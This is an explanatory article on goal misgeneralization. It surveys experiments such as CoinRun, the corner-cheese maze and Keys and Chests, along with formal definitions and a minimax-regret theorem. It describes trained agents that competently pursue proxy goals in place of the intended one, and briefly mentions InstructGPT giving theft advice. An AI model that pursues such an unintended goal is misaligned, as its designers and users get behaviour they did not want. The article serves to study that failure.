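# Failures of reinforcement learning under spurious correlations when the reward is correct

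## What does it mean to fail on a correct reward?

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a program does well throughout training, with a correct reward at every step, but afterwards competently pursues a goal other than the one the reward specifies. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and the program learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and kept avoiding obstacles and running to the end of the level.

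The reward function was correct. It rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, both in the training levels and in the later ones.

### Reinforcement learning and its terms

The program in this example learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Researchers call the program an agent and the world it acts in, here the game, its environment. At each step the environment is in some state s, which in CoinRun includes the positions of the character, enemies, platforms and coin. The agent takes an action a, such as jumping or stepping right, and the environment moves to a new state s′. A reward function R then takes s, a and s′ and returns a number. Langosco and colleagues write this as R: S × A × S → ℝ, where S and A are the sets of all valid states and actions. In CoinRun the reward is 10 when the character reaches the coin, which ends the episode (one play of a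 level), and 0 at every other step.

The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. For the coin agent the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and puts out a choice of action. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, usually with a discount on rewards that come late:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1, so a coin adds less to the return the later the agent reaches it. With the γ of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues use, a coin adds about 9.0 to the return if reached after 100 steps and about 6.1 if reached after 500.

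Training adjusts the network to raise the average return over the training distribution, which is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each occurs. It uses only the values that the reward function gives in those situations, not the rule behind them. For example, if an agent never sees a coin in the middle of a level during training, none of the rewards it receives bear on that case.

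In the coin agent's training levels, touching the coin coincides with reaching the right-hand end, but only touching the coin causes the reward. The link between reaching the right-hand end and the reward is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and the reward that holds in the training data even though the feature does not cause the reward. Machine learning researchers encountered this problem long before anyone looked for it in game-playing agents. For instance, researchers studying skin lesions noticed that their image classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler.

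Touching the coin is the intended goal, which the reward function rewards. Running to the right-hand end is a proxy goal, a different aim that earns nearly the same reward in training. Moving the coin produces a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. It also produces what may be called a distinguishing situation, in which an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses reward under the intended goal. For example, if the coin is on a platform halfway along the level, an agent that runs past it misses the 10 points. The original training levels contained no distinguishing situations.

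### Three meanings of a perfect reward

The claim that an agent had a perfect reward can mean three things, and what the experiments prove depends on which meaning is used.

Calling a reward correct may mean that the reward function is right in every possible situation, including ones that never came up in training. "Ten points for touching the coin, wherever it lies" is correct in this sense.

A weaker claim is that the rewards were right in every situation the agent met. Suppose a careless designer wanted an agent that collects coins but wrote "ten points for reaching the right-hand end". If every training level had the coin at that end, this rule would give the same rewards at the same moments as the proper rule. The rewards would be right throughout training although the function is wrong. *Outer vs inner misalignment* argues more generally that if a policy gets no further training in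 a new environment, the values the reward function would take there cannot affect its behaviour. That behaviour depends on the rewards the policy received in training and on its inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one solution among several that fit the data. The reward function's values outside training therefore determine only whether an observer should count the new behaviour as a failure.

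In the third sense, a reward is correct if its signal has no noise, meaning that each number delivered to the agent equals the value of the reward function, with no faulty sensor or rater error. A noisy signal can still be right on average, and then it is hard to tell what went wrong. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences in 2022, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) considers whether the model had learned a proxy goal. If training contained few harmful questions, then "give an informative answer" would have earned as much reward as the intended goal of being helpful, truthful and harmless. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the training reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's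 developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. The paper leaves the case open, which seems reasonable given this evidence.

The CoinRun experiment has none of these ambiguities, because a few lines of game code compute the reward. The reward function is correct wherever the coin is, the rewards given in training were correct, and the agent received them directly from the function, without a rater or sensor. The same is true of the other game experiments in which researchers first demonstrated the failure. In all of them, the agents fail even though the reward is perfect in the strictest sense.

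The failure requires training situations in which two goals earn the same reward, or so nearly the same that training hardly favours either. Cleaning up the reward signal does not break this tie, and neither does correcting the reward function for situations the agent will never meet in training. The tie makes the failure possible but not certain, since an agent trained on the same levels could also learn to look for coins.

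This failure differs from specification gaming, in which the designer writes a flawed reward function and the agent exploits the flaw. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two on the same grounds: goal misgeneralization can occur when the specification is correct. An agent that games a flawed reward function scores highly on it, whereas the coin agent, once the coin has moved, scores poorly on the reward function it was trained with.

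A separate failure arises when designers train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data such as human preferences, instead of writing the reward function themselves. The reward model can pick up spurious correlations from that data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) study this failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They distinguish it from failure on a correct reward by noting that reinforcement learning can still fail "even if the learned reward is perfect".

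### Competent failure and breakdown

Many policies stop acting competently under a distribution shift. In CoinRun, for example, the character may walk into an enemy or get stuck behind an obstacle, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. This is a capability failure. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order it does not know at first. During training, a partner that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a capability failure. When they kept the view normal but swapped in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent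 avoided obstacles as well as before. However, it followed the partner and kept receiving penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards.

The two outcomes also differ in reward. Idling or moving at random in that world usually earns 0 or 1, while following the wrong partner earns a large negative total. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. But how bad the result is depends on the environment. The coin agent loses the same 10 points by missing the coin as it would by falling into a pit.

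An observer can usually tell competence from breakdown by watching a platform game. For a definition that does not rest on the eye, Langosco and colleagues borrow a method that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did in an episode. On one explanation τ came from an agent that is optimizing some reward function R. On the other it came from a "device" d, a fixed rule with no aim. Each explanation gives τ a probability, averaged over the candidates with prior weights w:

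P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · w(R), summed over reward functions R

P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · w(d), summed over devices d

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and P_agent(τ) exceeds P_device(τ) on average. The first condition shows that the policy failed, and the second shows that it still acted as though it had a goal.

Langosco and colleagues tried this method on a 20 by 20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the trajectories that headed straight for the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for those that wandered at random until they hit upon a memorized path. The method sorted the cases correctly, but the researchers had built the trajectories by hand to represent each kind of behaviour. The result therefore supports the definition but provides little evidence about what trained networks do. The researchers concede that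 the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible prior weights over goals are hard to choose.

Shah and colleagues define the failure more loosely, to cover any learning system, but they require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. By "capable" they mean that a small amount of further tuning would get it to perform the task well. If the coin is on a ledge that requires a kind of jump the coin agent never learned, and the agent runs on to the end of the level, it meets the definition by Langosco and colleagues because it acts purposefully and scores badly. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. Their condition seems better for isolating the wrong goal as the cause, though it relies on a notion of capability that they describe as provisional.

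### History and names

The idea is older than the experiments. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea back to a message that Wei Dai posted on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. Wider discussion began in 2016, with essays by Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's essay, also titled *Optimization daemons* and published on the explanatory website Arbital, argued from evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, and in humans it produced brains with aims of their own. Those aims went along with reproduction at first, but stopped tracking it reliably as people began to share ideas and their abilities grew quickly. Yudkowsky called an optimizer that emerges inside another optimization process a "daemon".

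*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective. That objective need not match the one used in training. The paper calls the problem of making the two match inner alignment, and the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want outer alignment. It gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red. The reward function gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, a function that gives 1 for reaching something red would always give the same reward, so an agent moved to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects might go for either. The paper describes the risk as one where the agent's "capabilities might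 generalize while its objective does not".

Hubinger used the phrase "objective robustness failure" for this kind of failure in 2020, and the CoinRun experiments first appeared under that name in 2021. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues adopted it for the version published in 2022, partly because readers might think the older phrase referred to a badly specified reward.

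The definition of the failure changed along with its name. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search for ways to do so. The later definitions depend only on behaviour, so saying that the coin agent pursues the right-hand end of the level means only that its actions are good ones for getting there. The agent has misgeneralized its goal whether its network plans a route to the end or just has reflexes, such as jumping at obstacles and otherwise moving right. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and the definition by Shah and colleagues requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it.

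## What did the first controlled experiments show?

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments that deliberately produced goal misgeneralization, and Langosco and colleagues published an expanded version in 2022. In each experiment, the researchers make some feature of a game correlate with the reward, for instance by always putting the coin in the same place. They train an agent, then remove the correlation and watch what the agent does. The reward function stays the same throughout, and in most of the experiments the agent never sees the changed game during training. Because the researchers created the correlations themselves, the results can show that the failure exists and what affects it, but not how often it would arise in other problems, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge.

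The games came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. An agent trained on a single level can memorize a sequence of moves that fails in any other level. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels that differed in everything except the feature under test, so the agent had to learn general skills such as dodging enemies and finding routes.

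The agent saw only the pixels on the current screen and had no memory of earlier ones. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current screen. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, PPO makes the actor more likely to choose it in similar situations, but limits how far any one update can shift the policy. (In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxy goals, which a later section discusses.) Training lasted 200 million steps, or about 2,000 per level, and took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers found the same failures across ten training runs with different random seeds.

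### CoinRun with a moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or has used 1,000 steps. With enough training levels, the agents learned a nearly optimal policy for all levels. However, the unseen levels also had the coin at the far right, so success on them could not show whether an agent was looking for the coin or just running to the end.

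When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random but reachable place, the agent sometimes hit it by accident on its way to the end of the level. These accidents are common enough to make the raw score misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, without looking for coins, collected it in 55.50%.

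With 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, so it survives long enough to run into a few more coins. In one of their examples, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is still on the screen behind it, so its lack of memory cannot explain the behavior. Some of the researchers work for Aligned AI, a company that was developing a remedy for the problem, so they had an interest in showing that an ordinary agent fails.

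In an independent replication, Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing their agent in a version of the game where the coin was invisible but still gave its reward. If the agent had been finding the coin by sight, hiding it should have lowered the agent's score. Its average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same as before, which suggests that the agent had collected its coins by luck. This is better evidence than any video of the agent running past a coin, and Shah and colleagues describe the videos they put online as cherry-picked.

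Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline to estimate how often a policy that ignores the coin would miss it. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than this baseline, and the paper does not explain why.

One possible explanation is that the coin does attract the agent a little, perhaps when it lies close to the agent's path. Another is that the two figures measure different things. The researchers count an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. If the baseline is the share of all episodes in which the invisible coin goes uncollected, it would be higher because it also includes episodes in which the character died on the way. The replication by Shah and colleagues suggests that any attraction is small, but it used a different agent, so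 it cannot show which explanation is right. Armstrong and colleagues add that their scores differ considerably from those in the 2022 paper, and that one of its authors confirmed it had used a different baseline. The percentages in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, although all three groups agree about what the agent does.

### How much variety removes the failure

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%. On levels with randomly placed coins, they counted how often each agent missed the coin and went to the end. They also counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on levels like those in training.

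Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The effect is striking because the agent had little to gain from changing its behaviour. An agent that always runs right will still hit many of the randomly placed coins by accident. If it misses about 41% of them, as the agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues did, it fails to get the coin in only about 0.8% of all training levels. That loss was evidently enough for PPO to favour policies that look for the coin. Later researchers tested even rarer distinguishing situations, which the next section covers.

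The agent in the 2% experiment had seen levels like the test levels during training, with the coin placed anywhere. In a harder test, Shah and colleagues trained an agent only on levels where the coin was in the rightmost 20% of the level. This modest variation was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere, including in the left and middle parts of the level, where it had never seen one.

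Procgen's usual variation between levels did not have this effect, because levels that differ only in their platforms, enemies and pits contain no distinguishing situations.

### The maze with cheese in the corner

In the Procgen maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that the game normally places at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the normal game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. CoinRun gave the same result, but the proxy goal in the maze takes more skill. An agent can get far in CoinRun by pressing right and jumping, while every maze has different walls and the route to the corner may lead away from it for a stretch.

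The researchers next let the cheese's position vary within a square region in the upper right corner, and trained more agents with larger and larger regions. The corner was now an imperfect proxy, because the cheese was usually near the corner but not in it. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the agents kept heading for the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

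Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 15 of these agents more closely. Their training regions ranged from a single square to 15 by 15 squares, on a grid of 25 by 25. The agents trained with regions of 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 never went after cheese outside the upper right 5 by 5 squares.

The agent trained with a 5 by 5 region behaved less consistently. To test it, Mini and colleagues selected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, so the agent had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it sometimes went towards the corner and sometimes ended up at neither.

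The researchers predicted these choices from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the length of the path from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The nearer the cheese was, the more likely the agent was to go for it. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after accounting for the length of the path. Only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximizes its reward, because it cannot walk through walls.

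The researchers conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Its behaviour is roughly "go towards the corner, but take the cheese if it is close". During training this policy would have earned almost all the available reward, since going towards the corner always brought the agent close to the cheese. This proxy goal is more complicated than "go to the corner" and harder to detect, because the agent succeeds in most mazes.

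The amount of variety needed to fix the problem may depend on the environment. In CoinRun, coins in the last 20% of the level were enough. A 5 by 5 region also spans 20% of the maze grid's width and height, but it did not fix the maze agent. The difference is likely due to the layout of the games. In CoinRun, the character passes through the whole level from left to right, so "go right, but take the coin if it is close" works wherever the coin is. In a maze, an agent that heads for the corner may take a branch that never comes near the cheese.

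Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment that made the agent choose between an object's colour and its shape, which is relevant to the later question of which goal an agent learns.

### Keys and Chests

In CoinRun and the original corner maze, the proxy goal matched the reward perfectly during training. Keys and Chests, a game Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, tests a looser connection between the reward and a means of getting it. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests, and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, which uses up the key and earns the agent a reward. Picking up keys earns no reward.

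In training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open only three chests, and each key earns it one more reward. An agent that collects every key and opens chests along the way therefore does very well. The researchers then tested the agent on mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half of the keys are worthless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those too, leaving chests unopened.

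Of these two mistakes, collecting useless keys does less harm because it only delays the remaining rewards. With the researchers' discount factor of γ = 0.999, a 100-step detour reduces the value of a later chest by about 10%. An agent that gets stuck chasing the keys on display loses the remaining chests entirely. The average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but it is hard to say how much each mistake contributed, and there may also have been fewer rewards available in the test mazes.

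Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. "Collect all the keys first, then open the chests" seems to fit the behaviour about as well. Either way, the agent pursues keys that cannot earn it anything, even though it was never rewarded for collecting a key. Unlike the coin agent, it still sometimes does what the designers wanted. Chasing the displayed keys looks partly like a capability failure, since the agent has mistaken a picture for an object it can reach. Hoarding real keys is better evidence of a misgeneralized goal.

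### Are these just capability failures?

A sceptic might say that neural networks often do badly in situations that differ from their training, and that the coin agent is just one more case. Perhaps it never learned to recognize a coin except next to the end wall. The agent would then lack a capability, and saying it has the wrong goal would not explain anything more.

Langosco and colleagues accept that the agent might not recognize the coin when it is somewhere else, but their distinction concerns what the agent does next. In slides on the paper, they illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the image that the coin agent receives, which corrupts everything it sees. When only the coin moves, the agent can still get past enemies and pits in levels it has never seen. Its behaviour is also predictable. Someone who knows that an agent is heading for the upper right corner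 can trace its route through a new maze, but could not say where it would end up if they knew only that it had broken down.

The remedies also differ. A network that lacks skill may need more training or more varied levels, whereas the coin agent already had 100,000 varied levels and needed a small number with the coin in a different place.

This reply is a strong answer to the claim that the agent has simply broken down, but a weaker one to the claim that it cannot recognize the coin. Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal. By that definition, it matters whether a little further tuning could get the coin agent to collect coins. The 2% experiment did not test this, because it trained new agents from scratch. The agent's ability to run and jump suggests that it could learn quickly, but that is an inference.

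The evidence is better in the other two games. The Keys and Chests agent opens chests, so it can evidently recognize them. In the maze agent trained with the 5 by 5 region, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (grids of numbers computed from the image) that tracked the location of the cheese. These channels were about halfway through the network. When they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%.

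They could also often send the agent to a particular place in the maze by raising a single number at the corresponding position in one of these channels, although this did not work for every location. This agent therefore detects the cheese and can go to it, so a failure to recognize cheese cannot explain why it still goes to the corner in some mazes. However, tracking the cheese was useful during training because it appeared in many different squares. The coin agent always found the coin in the same place and did not need to track it, so the sceptic could still be right about what that agent can see.

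### Testing the definition on a grid

The formal definition requires comparing an agent with a device, or fixed rule. A calculation by Langosco and colleagues illustrates this comparison on a 20 by 20 grid, where the possible moves are up, down, left and right.

On the agent explanation, the possible goals are the accessible squares of the grid, all with equal prior weight. For each goal, the calculation assumes that the agent takes the best move towards it with probability 1 − ε and a random move with probability ε. Nobody knows the right value of ε, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1:

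P(τ | R) = ∫₀¹ P_ε(τ | R) dε

Here R is the reward function that gives 1 for reaching the chosen square and 0 otherwise, and P_ε(τ | R) is the probability of the trajectory τ for a particular ε. The device explanation allows for random moves in the same way. But a device detects only what kind of square is directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal), not its own position on the grid, and has a fixed response to each kind. All such rules have equal prior weight.

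The researchers constructed four types of trajectory, all starting from random squares. The table gives the natural logarithm of each probability, so a number closer to zero means a better explanation. The last column gives the resulting probability that an agent produced the trajectory.

| Type of trajectory | Location of the goal | What the trajectory does | log P_agent | log P_device | Probability of an agent |
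|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success as in training | Usual square | Takes the shortest path to the goal | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random square | Takes the shortest path to the usual square | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Usual square | Moves at random for 50 steps, but follows a memorized path to the goal if it crosses it | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | Random square | Takes the shortest path to the goal | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

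The agent explanation fits the three purposeful types much better than the device explanation does. For goal misgeneralization, the trajectory's natural log probability is −14.1 under the agent explanation and −30 under the device explanation, which makes it about 8 million times more probable under the former. One of the candidate goals, the usual square, accounts for every move. The device explanation can account for a straight run, but when the path turns in open space at the right point, it has to treat the turn as a random move. The two successful types are also classed as agent behavior, but they are not failures because they earn a high reward.

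The result for the capability failure is less decisive. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of (1/4)⁵⁰, whose natural logarithm is about −69. The agent and device explanations both score near this value because the moves have almost no pattern for either to capture. The 0.0674 probability of an agent means odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of a device, which is the right answer, but the odds in the other cases are millions to one.

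The grid has at most a few hundred possible goals, and the best route to each is easy to compute. In CoinRun, situations are screen images, the possible reward functions over them are too numerous to list, and the best behavior for each is hard to compute. Langosco and colleagues mention the option of training a new agent on each candidate reward function to see what trajectories it produces. At about 30 hours of computing per agent, 1,000 candidates would take 30,000 hours and cover very few of the possibilities. They therefore did not apply the calculation to their trained agents. They also note that systems containing several agents do not fit naturally into a choice between one agent and one device.

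Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose which goals and devices to include, and this choice could change the answer. "Always press right" counts as a device, and if the coin agent did nothing else, this explanation might fit its behaviour at least as well as any goal. The case for calling it an agent depends on how it gets around monsters and pits, and on whether the list of devices includes rules complicated enough to do the same. The definition also does not specify how low the reward must be. This matters little for an agent that never looks for the cheese, but more for the one that reaches the cheese in 71.4% of difficult mazes.

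## Why does correct reward in training leave the goal undetermined?

On CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are the same at every step. If one designer used the first rule and another used the second, and both started from identical networks with the same random seed, training would produce the same policy for both.

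If the coin then moves, both copies will do the same thing. If they run to the end of the level, the first designer's agent has failed and the second designer's has succeeded. If they go for the coin, the first designer's agent has succeeded and the second's has failed. More training on the same kind of level cannot help the first designer.

Armstrong and colleagues write this case out formally. Let E be the set of training levels and E′ the set of later levels. Let R be the intended goal, R′ the proxy goal, and π^R a policy that earns as much as possible under R. On CoinRun's training levels R = R′, so the same policies are best for both goals. An agent with policy π misgeneralizes its goal if

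π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R on E, but π ≈ π^R′ ≉ π^R on E′.

The training rewards bear only on the first half of this condition.

The two functions can return different numbers and still have the same optimal policies in training. For example, one could give 3 points for reaching the right-hand end and the other 10 for touching the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses this weaker condition, and calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. Its example is an agent that learns from labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to predict the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they predict different labels only when the engineer would make a mistake.

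### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Even perfect information about the agent's best behaviour does not determine the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this observation to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell.

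Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's reward function. The first comes only from how rewards are represented, and no experiment can remove it. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set is the first shifted and rescaled. A reward function that gives the same number everywhere is also consistent with any behaviour, because nothing the agent does can raise its return. The second kind, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one where the observer has watched the agent.

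They build on a theorem by Andrew Ng and Russell. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the policy's expected return from each state. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, following the policy gives at least as high an expected return as taking action a once and then following the policy.

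Each environment in which the observer watches the agent adds more inequalities of this kind, and the true reward function must satisfy them all. An observer who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can remove the experimental ambiguity completely with a few well-chosen environments. Cao and colleagues study agents that also gain something by keeping their choices partly random. They prove that watching such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors, determines its reward function up to a constant.

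Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental ambiguity, when the situations that would distinguish between possible goals appear only after training. One possible remedy is to include some of those situations in training, as the researchers did with randomly placed coins.

But the comparison has limits, because an observer who cannot decide between two reward functions can report both, while a trained policy has to act when the coin is in a new place, even though its training gave no reason to prefer either goal. The observer in Amin and Singh's model also sees behaviour that is exactly optimal in every environment, so a single informative environment can be enough to tell the two reward functions apart. Reinforcement learning raises an average return, in which each situation counts only in proportion to how often it occurs, so a single distinguishing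 level among 100,000 would barely change the average.

### A model of rare distinguishing situations

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies what happens when situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals occur only rarely in training. In its model, a level θ is one complete layout of the environment, such as a maze with particular positions for the walls, mouse and cheese. The policy observes which level it is in, so it can behave differently in each. V(π; θ) is policy π's average return in level θ under the intended goal.

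The regret of a policy is the return it loses compared with the best possible policy in the same level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π*; θ) − V(π; θ), taking the maximum over all policies π*.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) contrasts regret with the unspecified "low reward" of the 2022 definition. Regret also doesn't penalize a policy for failing an impossible level. If walls surround the cheese, every policy scores 0, but regret is also 0 because no policy could have done better.

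Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels relative to an intended goal and a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. If the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a regret of more than C under the intended goal. For example, if the cheese is far from the corner, a mouse that goes straight to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy goal but gets no reward under the intended goal.

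The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently. They depend on whether a level penalizes pursuing the proxy goal, regardless of whether pursuing the intended goal would score badly on the proxy goal. A distinguishing level also does not have to penalize every proxy-seeking policy. If the mouse cannot reach the corner, every policy is equally good for the proxy goal, including one that happens to find the cheese.

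The model represents distribution shift as an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment (the agent's use after training). All other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is most concerning when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training has finite computing power, so it may not find the best policy. The model therefore assumes only that training finds some policy whose average return on the training levels is within a tolerance ε of the best possible average. Returns range from 0 to 1.

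### Theorem 1 and its proof

By Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that is within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment, where its average regret is more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy follows a proxy-optimal course that loses more than C, which exists by the definition of such a level. In all other levels, it follows any proxy-optimal course.

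In training, this policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal. On the distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, since no return is above 1 or below 0. Its average loss is therefore

training loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε,

which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it again loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C on each distinguishing level:

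deployment loss > (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC.

For example, suppose that 1% of training levels (α = 0.01) and 90% of deployment levels (β = 0.9) are distinguishing. Suppose also that training gets within 0.02 of the best average return (ε = 0.02), and that the proxy-seeking policy loses more than half of the maximum return in each distinguishing deployment level (C = 0.5). On average, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance, and more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment. If the best possible policy averages 0.95 in both settings, the proxy-seeking policy averages at least 0.94 in training and less than 0.50 in deployment.

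In the CoinRun case with no displaced coins, α = 0, so the condition α ≤ ε holds even if ε is 0. Perfect optimization on the training levels would therefore not rule out the failure.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that a bad policy can meet the training standard, not that training is likely to find it. A policy that pursues the intended goal in every level also always meets this standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias, which would affect which of the two policies training finds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this open question by examining how an agent's training history could help predict its behaviour in new situations.

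The same arithmetic also allows a capability failure. In the numerical example, a policy that stood still in every distinguishing level would lose at most 0.01 in training, which is also within the tolerance. The theorem shows that rare levels do little to constrain behaviour, but it does not explain why an agent would pursue a proxy goal in them instead of doing something useless.

The proxy-seeking policy can also stay within the tolerance when α exceeds ε. The proof assumes the largest possible loss of 1 in each distinguishing training level, but the real loss may be smaller. If the policy loses 0.6 in each, its average training loss is 0.6α, so with ε = 0.02 it stays within the tolerance until α reaches about 3.3%.

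A policy that pursues the proxy goal only some of the time can stay within the tolerance even when distinguishing levels make up an even larger share α of training. Suppose α is 10% and the policy loses 0.6 in a third of the distinguishing levels and nothing in the others. Its average training loss is 0.1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.02, just within the tolerance. The maze agent behaved somewhat like this, taking the cheese when it was close and otherwise often heading for the corner.

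But a larger α does limit the damage. Suppose the distinguishing levels in deployment are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in training, and likewise for the non-distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels are then β/α times as common in deployment, so a loss in those levels grows by that factor. Since the total training loss is at most ε, the deployment loss is at most

ε × β/α.

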